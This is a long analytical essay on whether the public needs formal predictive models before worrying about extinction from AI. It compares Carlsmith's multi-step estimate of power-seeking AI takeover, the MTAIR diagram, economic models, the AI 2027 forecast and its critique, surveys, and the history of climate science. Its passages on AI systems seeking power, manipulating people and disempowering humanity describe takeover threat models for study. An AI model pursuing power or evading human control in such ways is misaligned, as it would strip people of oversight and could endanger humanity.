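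Alexander was answering a March 2023 blog post in which Cowen argued that nobody had foreseen what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that AI would be just as hard to predict. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy.

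Cowen did not spell out that step, so Alexander guessed at the reasoning behind it. Perhaps Cowen meant that there have been a hundred major inventions since farming and none has killed us all. Alexander replied that, about a dozen times, a species in the human line has produced a more intelligent successor that then wiped it out. His version of prehistory is doubtful, since nobody knows why most of those species disappeared, but he only needs to show that Cowen must justify choosing one set of cases over another.

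Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction has a 1 per cent chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. But thinking of more outcomes doesn't make us safer. The aliens might be missionaries, or traders looking for uranium, or long dead, and by this reasoning each addition to the list would make an attack less likely.

Alexander also considers the idea that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He recalls doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

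Alexander's own starting point has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 per cent chance. But suppose bloxors must be exactly one of greeblic, mondic or tarvic. We know nothing about any of the three, yet they can't each have a 50 per cent chance, because the chances must add up to 100 per cent. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify a low number or a high one. Alexander's estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction from AI comes from his judgement of the arguments, and it is a bare probability like the others.

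In a reply to the same post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that doom is a distant possibility. He argued that the broad outcome can be predictable even when the details are not. Early in the Industrial Revolution, nobody could have foreseen the aeroplane, but an observer might well have predicted that countries with industry would dominate those without it. Similarly, he expects that if people build machines that are smarter and faster than they are, can copy themselves and have goals, the machines will end up in control by default. He also argued that if we knew nothing about the future these machines would choose, we should expect a bad one, because most possible arrangements of matter contain no people.

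The last step repeats the mistake that Alexander found in Cowen, since we learn no more from counting arrangements of matter than from counting the motives of aliens. Companies keep the AI systems that do roughly what customers want, rather than picking at random from everything possible. Mowshowitz's case therefore rests on his claim that control methods that work on today's systems will fail on much more capable ones. Unlike "nobody knows", that claim can be debated with arguments and evidence.

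Cowen could also say that if nobody can foresee the effects of building AI, nobody can foresee the effects of stopping it either, so we may as well favour economic growth, which has served us well. Mowshowitz answers that he would not board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land, even if he were bound to fly some day. He would work on making planes safer first. That is persuasive as long as waiting is possible, but Cowen doubts that it is because he expects China to go ahead regardless.

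One reply to Cowen's request for a mathematical model is to consider what such a model would have looked like ten million years ago, if the question had been whether the descendants of apes threatened the descendants of ground sloths. Apes and ground sloths lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed an ape in a fight, and there was no trend of apes killing more and more sloths to extrapolate. To see the danger, an observer would have had to make up a story in which the apes' descendants invented weapons, and Cowen would presumably not have accepted a story as a model. Humans eventually reached the Americas and the giant sloths there died out, though researchers still dispute how much hunting and climate each contributed.

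The example shows that a real danger can exist when nobody could have modelled it, so the lack of a model cannot prove safety. But it is little evidence of how likely a danger is, because we chose it knowing how it ended. An observer making the same argument ten million years ago would have had to make it about every clever animal, and would nearly always have been wrong. Chimpanzees, for example, are far more intelligent than mice but have never come close to controlling them.

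### A route people can picture

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most doubters want something simpler than a formal model. When fears of extinction reached the national news in September 2026, he noticed that sceptics with quite different politics kept asking how software inside a computer could kill people outside it. He complained that AI researchers rarely think hard about this because they assume a clever enough AI would find a way. Smith's answer was an engineered pandemic, which a malicious person might start with an AI's help or an AI might start by itself.

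A causal story in words can explain how the world would end, but not how likely that is, so it meets half of Cowen's demand. Readers can also break the story into steps and ask experts about each one, which they can't do with a p(doom).

Smith, however, advised his readers not to listen to the experts. Many biologists doubt that even a very capable AI could design such a disease without much better data. Smith replied that they know how hard the task is for humans, but it may not be as hard for AI. Forecasters had given AI little chance of soon solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and it had just done so. His warning against overconfidence is reasonable, but a mathematical proof can be checked on a computer, while biology needs experiments on living things, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about biology. And if readers dismiss every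 expert's doubt as a failure to imagine what AI can do, no expert could ever show them that the story is wrong.

Detailed stories can also make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. If a route to catastrophe has five steps, and each has an even chance of working given the ones before, the whole route has about a 3 per cent chance, though a vivid telling may make it feel much more likely. But one route is only part of the total risk. If governments made engineered pandemics nearly impossible, people who had been persuaded by that story alone might conclude that AI was safe, even though other routes might remain.

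Russell doubts that we could name the right route to extinction. He told NDTV that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans might make them extinct, because they don't understand nuclear weapons. If AI were as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, any route we could describe might be the wrong one. This argument is a good reason not to treat the lack of a convincing route as proof of safety, but it is much less promising as a way to persuade the public, because sceptics doubt its premise that AI will be that far ahead. Smith's pandemic is easier for them to accept, since they already know that diseases kill people.

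### Waiting for a disaster

Some people doubt that words of any kind will be enough and expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an AI accident or attack that does serious harm but leaves most people alive to respond. Russell told an NDTV summit in February 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986, would get world leaders to regulate AI. He later told the writer Nils Gilman that the head of one AI company expected the same and considered it the best case, because otherwise governments would do nothing until something worse and irreversible happened.

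In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like. Russell suggested a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's banks for weeks. Most of the deaths would be among people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. He put the death toll at about 4,000 for Chernobyl and 20 million for COVID, so "Chernobyl-scale" could cover a wide range.

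Gilman's essay also describes a case that doesn't fit the theory. In 2026 Anthropic released a model, Fable 5, that had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. Officials were evidently able to act on a test result, without waiting for a disaster. But the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, which suggests a near miss may not hold attention for long.

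Others reject the theory outright, and their main example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want nuclear disarmament. These critics say that the disasters usually cited, such as Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001, are the wrong comparison, because politicians could wait for them to happen before acting without putting their own lives at stake. They argue that if politicians came to believe a single AI accident could kill them too, they would treat it like the threat of war.

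The nuclear example supports this case less than it seems to. Governments acted before the first explosion by building the bomb in secret, which is not evidence about public concern. They also had physicists' calculations of how much uranium a bomb would need, so this is a poor example of acting without a model. The disarmament proposals came only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

People might not draw the right lesson from a warning shot either. A blackout caused by AI would be direct evidence only that AI can cause blackouts, and people could reasonably disagree about what it implied for extinction. If engineers restored the power within a week, many would take that as proof that such accidents are manageable. One reader who disagreed with the nuclear argument accepted that people need something visceral, but thought it could be fictional, such as a film or a detailed scenario. If that is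 right, a story like Smith's could have some of the persuasive effect of a disaster without anyone dying.

### What each view predicts

Price and Alexander argue about how people ought to reason, so the public could ignore both without proving either wrong. But if people do reason as the two recommend, their arguments also imply something about when concern should rise.

| View | When concern should rise | What would count against it |
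|---|---|---|
| A model must come first | After a credible model appears | Concern that rises before there is one |
| The worse the outcome, the lower the bar | When respected experts warn of an extreme outcome, even at low odds | Prominent warnings that leave people unmoved |
| Ignorance is not safety | When AI surprises people and experts admit they can't predict it | People who relax on hearing that experts are unsure |
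| People need a causal path | After a specific route becomes widely known | Concern that rises with no route in view |
| People need a warning shot | Soon after a visible incident | A lasting rise with no incident |

A warning from scientists might be enough to make people believe in a risk, while it takes an incident to make them give it higher priority. How strongly people respond matters as well as when they respond. If people follow Price, a warning of a 1 per cent chance of extinction should worry them nearly as much as one of 20 per cent, because both are far above the threshold for concern.

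Often, though, several possible causes occur close together. Even Smith could not say why one researcher's resignation in September 2026 drew so much more attention than earlier ones, since it came soon after both the Navier–Stokes result and the Hugging Face attack. Periods in which only one thing changed are the most useful. If concern rose after well-known scientists gave a warning in a year with no serious incident, that would favour Price's view over that of people waiting for a disaster like Chernobyl. Separating the effect of describing a causal path from that of stating only a probability would take an experiment.

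## Attempts to model the risk from AI, and how they were received

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. This candidate model had been online for two years when Cowen said in May 2023 that he could find no model of how AI would end the world. Others have since built diagrams, growth models and simulations. Most of these are formal predictive models, but none is a validated model of extinction, and their builders had to guess many of the inputs.

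### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that advanced AI systems would permanently take control from humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what power could do for them.

Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 40 per cent for step 5, for instance, is the chance of a complete takeover if AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. A forum summary, *AI Probability Trees*, goes through his figures step by step. The last two columns below are invented examples of what a more worried and a less worried reader might enter.

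| Step | Carlsmith | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 50% |
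| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 20%** | **about 0.6%** |

None of the invented answers looks extreme, yet one total is more than 30 times the other. Most of the difference comes from steps 3 and 5, which are each three times as high in one column as in the other and together account for a factor of nine. Nobody has observed how often either step happens, so there is no data to show which column is closer to the truth.

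Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped mainly to make the debate more productive. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40 to 57 per cent each would be enough to double the total. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 per cent, then decided that 4 per cent was more accurate. He thought the gap between their answers was tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

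The way Carlsmith divided up the problem may also have affected his estimate. Six steps that each have an 80 per cent chance give a total of only 26 per cent. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that listing everything that must happen for a disaster may push people towards low estimates. They could instead list everything that must go right for humanity to become safe. If there are four such things, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all four go right is 41 per cent, so the chance that something goes wrong is 59 per cent. Carlsmith's total also leaves out disasters that take some other route, and the newsletter reports that he would have added a couple of percentage points for those.

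### Drawing the causes

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an influence diagram. Each box represents something uncertain, and an arrow between two boxes means that one affects the other. Users can enter a range of values instead of a single figure. The software picks a random value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible risks.

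Giving each step a range of probabilities can change the overall estimate as well as show how uncertain it is. Suppose two steps each have a chance of either 10 or 70 per cent, with the two figures equally likely. Each step averages 40 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives 16 per cent. But if both chances depend on how hard AI is to control, they will be high together or low together. The combined chance is then either 1 or 49 per cent, which averages 25 per cent. A diagram can show this dependence with arrows from the shared cause, which a plain list of probabilities leaves out.

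The diagram's builders hoped that sharing it would get opponents to argue about particular assumptions. They cited a long dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan, which California then made law. However, biologists can examine an oil platform directly. The builders noted that one AI expert might put 15 per cent in a box where another puts 80, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters.

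When researchers tried the model in a workshop, they sometimes disagreed about what its boxes meant. They found "advanced capabilities" too vague, and they could imagine a quiet takeover by manipulation without first causing trillion-dollar damage. They also suggested giving the model's result no more weight than general reasons for doubt, such as the calm of financial markets.

One person involved in MTAIR thought it might meet Cowen's challenge, and suggested that it could settle a market on the prediction site Manifold. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, the market would resolve to "yes" only if Cowen publicly acknowledged such a model by 15 October 2023. The outcome therefore depended on Cowen's opinion, and he did not count the toy simulation of AI deception that a reader had sent him as evidence. The model he did welcome that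 year, by Ely and Szentes, gave no probability of doom, so he seems to have wanted a mechanism more than a number. MTAIR offers less of a mechanism, since it includes the probability of a takeover without deriving it from anybody's incentives.

### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones assumes that a year of life at today's living standards is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the best number of years to run AI is

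T = 1/δ − v/g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, v is the value of a year of life and g is the growth rate. With Jones's figures, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. With growth compounding continuously, people would by then be 55 times as rich, but there would have been a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way.

Small changes to the assumptions overturn this result. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, T is −10, so society should never start. If the risk stays at 1 per cent but extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the best time to stop can fall to between four and five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones also found that people would accept much more danger if AI lengthened their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years.

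The user of this model has to supply the extinction risk. The formula can then help them decide what to do about it, but it gives someone who doubts the 1 per cent figure no reason to believe it.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also economists, wrote a paper on the economics of p(doom) that compares several futures, from extinction to abundance, by the welfare each would bring. They found that in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more to reduce it. Their conclusion resembles Price's low bar, but they reached it through the kind of formal work Cowen had asked for.

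### What happened at the journals

Growiec and Prettner then followed Cowen's advice and tried to publish. Growiec, a professor who has spent most of his career on growth theory, says that conference audiences liked the paper, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One of those journals specialises in the study of the future, and its editors said the topic was outside its scope.

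When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees recommended rejecting it. One complained that the probabilities were "highly subjective" and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that empirical data could come only from past cases in which humanity had lost control of an AI and died out, and that the paper's main argument did not depend on any particular probability.

The referee's complaint is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It is also awkward for Cowen, who wants both formal models and peer review, because the reviewers rejected a formal model for lacking data that nobody can collect.

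One paper's history is weak evidence about journals in general. Editors at good journals reject many papers on every subject without review, and this paper may have had faults its author did not see. A leading economics journal published Jones's paper in 2024. Another researcher told Growiec that, after many rejections, they had gotten about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review.

Even so, a mild reluctance among editors would weaken Cowen's inference from the lack of papers. In the earlier example, the missing papers lowered a newcomer's estimate of the danger from 30 per cent to about 22. If editors' reluctance halved the chance that a model would be published, whether or not the danger is real, the estimate would fall only to 27 per cent.

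### The AI 2027 forecast

The model that reached the most people accompanied a story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The story describes month by month how AI might take over AI research, become superintelligent and then, in one of two endings, kill everyone. One of its five research supplements forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

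The simpler version of that forecast uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. The forecasters started from an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that an AI succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. They then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster said a month and a half, and another, Lifland, said ten years. They gave about a 40 per cent chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace, before allowing for AI speeding up research, and another 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

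The critic whose post Cowen welcomed that June was a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. His main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the last, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The doublings take less than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the curve predicts an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. Getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half of working time takes 10 doublings, or 29 months. Getting there from 15 nanoseconds takes 46 doublings, but just under 45 months. If every doubling took the same time, starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the result by more than 13 years.

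The example shows that the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. It depends mostly on the 4.5 months and the 10 per cent, and the forecasters had treated the 10 per cent as certain in their simulations. Nobody would seriously apply the curve to an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the forecasters used it only until the horizon reached their threshold.

Another of titotal's tests gives more reason to doubt that data will settle the matter. He fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 results. Both matched the past closely, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He also ran the forecasters' formula for AI-assisted research backwards. It implied that progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had written that AI tools had sped up progress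 by only 3 to 30 per cent.

The forecasters preferred a more complicated version, in which they fitted a curve to scores on a research test. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of that curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates.

Lifland accepted some of these points and changed the write-up. In his Marginal Revolution post, Cowen called a reply by some of the team a "not very good non-response". Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique but thought that titotal was holding a forecast about society to the standards of physics. He argued that most other claims about the future of AI would fail the same scrutiny much sooner, and that people have to make decisions now with whatever forecasts they have. This is a fair defence of making a rough model, but a weaker one of presenting it as rigorous research, which is what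 had prompted titotal's critique.

Mowshowitz also dismissed Cowen's call for peer review as absurd, arguing that a detailed public critique followed by corrections is a review by peers. One of his readers objected that a journal's referees would have reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, whereas few of its readers would ever see the public critique.

Lifland's account of the drafting supports that reader. The team showed drafts of the story to many people, but almost none of them looked at the write-up of the timelines model. The team asked a few forecasters to check the model, but their main role was to estimate its inputs, and nobody raised titotal's objections. Even so, Growiec's experience suggests that a journal might not have sent the paper to a referee.

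### The story or the model

*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks, but this does not prove that a model can rouse the public, because the model was only a small part of the site. Lifland estimated that the model had taken about 5 per cent as much effort as the story.

The story was only partly based on the model. Kokotajlo recalled that the team first chose 2027 because it was his median date for human-level AI, which he had based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because rewriting everything would have taken too long and he still considered it the single most likely year. The plot drew directly on the forecast of computing power, but the ending in which everyone dies was not based on any calculation of how likely that was.

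Many readers apparently believed that the supplements had generated the story. One commenter said that most of the people he had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that they had not. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. If he is right, the model may have reassured people who never opened it. That would support Cowen's descriptive claim a little, since the presence of a model would matter to the public even if its quality did not. But nobody compared these readers with people who had seen the story alone, so the visitor numbers can't separate the model's effect from the story's.

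### A revised forecast and what data can test

Older timeline models used estimates of how much computing the human brain does, or how much it would take to train something like it, to predict when AI developers would have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. A well-known 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2050.

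The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, relies mainly on METR's tests instead. It has three stages. The first predicts when AI will do all of a leading project's coding. The second predicts how much longer AI will take to match the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. This speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, it stalls until companies add more computing power.

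The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later. Its typical date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the shift came from changes in how the team modelled AI's effect on research, which influenced their views more than the new evidence since April. A forecast that depends more on the choice of equations than on the data can be open to inspection and still not be very reliable. Lifland evidently thought so, because he added about a year and a half to the model's median, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

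Yet the model changed at least one person's mind. Kokotajlo wrote that it clashed with his intuitions, and that he had moved to later dates mostly because he trusted the model more. He is far from a typical member of the public, but Cowen expects formal work to have this kind of effect on people who follow it closely.

Only part of such a model can be checked. METR can add each new AI system to its graph, and economists can follow AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in early 2027, which is close enough for readers to see whether it was right. Companies can try to measure how much AI speeds up research, but this is harder. The *AI 2027* team says only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

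None of these observations would show whether humans will lose control of AI. If METR's trend continued unchanged for five years, step 1 of Carlsmith's argument would become nearly certain, and his total would rise from 5 to about 8 per cent. Steps 3 and 5 would still depend on judgement. The evidence is therefore strongest on how capable AI will become, which optimists and pessimists often agree about, and weakest on whether capable AI would take over.

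### Surveys of researchers

Many of the best-known figures for AI risk come from asking people for estimates, not from formal models. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) explains that the survey asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority with high estimates raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Newspapers could accurately report either figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

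The survey also showed how much answers can depend on wording. According to the AI Futures Project, the researchers' median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. Respondents working from a model of AI progress would probably not have given answers 69 years apart for two similar definitions. The survey is poor evidence that the probability is 5 per cent, but it is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, which matters if the public follows elite cues.

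Definitions can make an even bigger difference. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as severe damage to democracy or privacy, so its results sound far more alarming than most estimates of extinction. The expert panel that Narayanan advises used a definition that required the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent.

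### Asking the machines

AI systems now make forecasts of this kind. The project that Harford described, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), began in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO puts the same questions to four leading AI models and takes the median of their answers. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO is due to publish new forecasts every week, according to the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) page.

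At its launch, AIRO's estimate was a 0.47 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6 per cent chance by 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, and human experts had estimated 2 per cent on a similar question a few months earlier. Harford reported a 2050 figure of less than 5 per cent, which he thought readers might or might not find reassuring.

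The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because, in July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to track records applies here too, since forecasts can be scored only on events that people survive to observe.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement probably doesn't come from independent reasoning. References to surveys, experts or forecasters appeared in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, so the models may largely be repeating published numbers. Treating the researchers' survey and the models' answers as separate evidence may therefore count some opinions twice.

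AIRO, like a panel of experts, is not a formal predictive model. Anyone with access to the same AI models can repeat the questions, but nobody can look inside a language model, find its assumption about how hard AI is to control, and change it.

The institute can ask "what if" questions. When a question assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than an AI model had forecast, the model's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Human forecasters have answered similar questions about smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected losses from cybercrime by 2031 to be about 52 per cent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. In 2031 people can compare actual losses with the forecast for whichever pace occurred, but they can't observe what the losses would have been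 at the other pace, so even this fairly modest claim about AI's effects can be only partly checked.

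## Climate change and ozone: what came before public concern

Climate change is the best case for Cowen's view that a model should come first. Scientists had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide decades before most people heard of it. A calculation also came before the alarm about the ozone layer. But Americans took about twenty years to respond to modern climate models and only a year or two to respond to the ozone warning, so the existence of a model can't fully explain the public's response.

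### From Arrhenius to the Charney report

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand how much the Earth would warm if the air held more carbon dioxide. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off. He found that each doubling of the gas adds about the same amount of warming, which in modern notation is

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one and S is the warming from a doubling. Arrhenius put S at 5 or 6 °C. This was a formal predictive model, and it alarmed nobody. Arrhenius mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, thought that burning coal would take thousands of years to make much difference, and rather liked the idea of a warmer Sweden. Many physicists rejected the theory anyway. They believed that water vapour already absorbed the heat in question, and that the oceans would soak up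 any extra carbon dioxide.

Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, showed that the oceans were not absorbing all the carbon dioxide people emitted. He began measuring the gas in the air on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in 1958, when the level was about 315 parts per million, and within a few years he could see it rising. By 1988 it was about 351. Keeling's curve is a trend line, so it showed that the gas was building up but did not predict its effects.

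In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald of a US government laboratory used a computer model of a single column of air to calculate how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth's surface. The model calculated how much radiation each layer of the column absorbed and gave off, adjusted the layer's temperature, and repeated this until incoming and outgoing energy matched. Wherever the temperature dropped too steeply with height, the model mixed the layers, as rising warm air does in the real atmosphere. Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C if the amount of water vapour stayed the same. But warm air can hold more vapour, which traps more heat. When they let the vapour increase with temperature, the warming was about 2.4 °C.

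A sceptic could see how much of the result depended on water vapour and dispute that part. The model also predicted that the upper atmosphere would cool while the surface warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Later measurements confirmed the prediction.

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge whether climate models were sound. The panel examined elaborate models from two groups, Manabe's and one led by James Hansen at NASA, which projected roughly 2 to 4 °C of warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. It widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5 °C to allow for what the models might have left out. This well-known range was therefore partly expert judgement, and scientists barely narrowed it for the next four decades.

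Carbon dioxide is now about 50% higher than before the Industrial Revolution. At that level, Arrhenius's formula gives an eventual warming of 0.9 °C at the bottom of Charney's range and 2.6 °C at the top. This threefold difference matters a lot for planning a sea wall, but it is much smaller than the difference between the two invented readers of Carlsmith's argument about AI, which was a factor of more than 30. Even the bottom of Charney's range meant that the world would warm.

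### The summer of 1988

Most Americans knew nothing about this work. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) that only 38 per cent of American adults in a 1981 survey said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. The figure was still 39 per cent in 1986, according to polls collected in Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers's *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (2007), although the models had improved and several years had broken temperature records between the two surveys.

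| Year | Science | Public and government |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius calculates the warming from carbon dioxide | |
| 1958 | Keeling begins his measurements | |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald publish their model | |
| 1979 | Charney's panel estimates 1.5 to 4.5 °C per doubling | |
| 1981 | Hansen's group forecasts visible warming | 38% have heard of the greenhouse effect |
| 1986 | | 39% have heard of it |
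| 1988 | Hansen testifies in June | 58% have heard of it by September |
| 1990 | First report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 74% have heard of it |
| 1992 | | Governments sign the UN climate convention |

When pollsters in 1981 described carbon dioxide changing the weather, nearly two-thirds of people called it a somewhat or very serious problem. This is weak evidence of worry, because people will call many things serious if a pollster mentions them, but it does suggest that few of them wanted to see a predictive model first. They also hardly understood the cause. Canadians in one survey were split about equally between blaming industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration.

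The models also did not settle how worried officials should be. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that the warming could be catastrophic. Days later, the National Academy of Sciences, drawing on much the same science, issued a report that *The New York Times* summed up as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it".

Hansen's appearances before Congress come close to an experiment. In November 1987 he testified that serious warming was coming, but reporters paid little attention because a severe winter storm was filling the newspapers. He told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might get more attention in hot weather. They held the next one on 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heat wave, on a day of record temperature in Washington, and Hansen made the front pages. American newspapers printed ten times as many articles on global warming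 in 1988 as in 1987, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills.

Hansen's language changed more in seven months than the models did. In June he said he was 99 per cent confident that the world was really getting warmer, because the Earth was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980. That was roughly three times the normal year-to-year variation, and he put the odds of it happening by chance at about one in a hundred. He was less definite about the cause, but some reporters wrote that he was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. No scientist could have shown that, so part of the alarm was based on a claim the models did not support.

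According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), droughts in the early 1970s made a wider public suspect that people were already damaging the climate, while experts were still arguing about what pollution would do to it. But weather alone does not make people afraid of carbon dioxide. The summer of 1936, during the Dust Bowl, was one of the hottest in American history, yet hardly anyone blamed coal, since Arrhenius's theory was out of favour. When a heat wave came in 1988, scientists had an explanation ready, and one of them was willing to give it on television. The drought that year worked as a focusing event because of this theory, which had been available for two decades before the drought drew attention to it.

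Recent environmental scares had also prepared people to worry about warming. Television had shown maps of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and many viewers thought that ozone loss and global warming were the same problem. Some of the new concern about warming therefore came from confusing it with ozone loss, which had its own models.

Governments acted on climate change before scientists had finished checking the forecast. In 1990 the IPCC, which governments had set up to assess the science, reported that unequivocal detection of the human effect on the climate was probably a decade or more away. Two years later, governments signed a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone action, though the convention did not oblige them to cut emissions by any fixed amount.

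The most convincing checks came around that time or later. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, Hansen's group predicted that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 once they allowed for differences between the modellers' assumptions about emissions and other influences and what actually happened.

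### What moved opinion afterwards

By the 2000s nearly all Americans had heard of global warming, but their concern fluctuated. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the share who worried about it "a great deal" in Gallup polls rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in 2007, then fell to 28 per cent in 2010. Scientists did not become less sure between 2007 and 2010.

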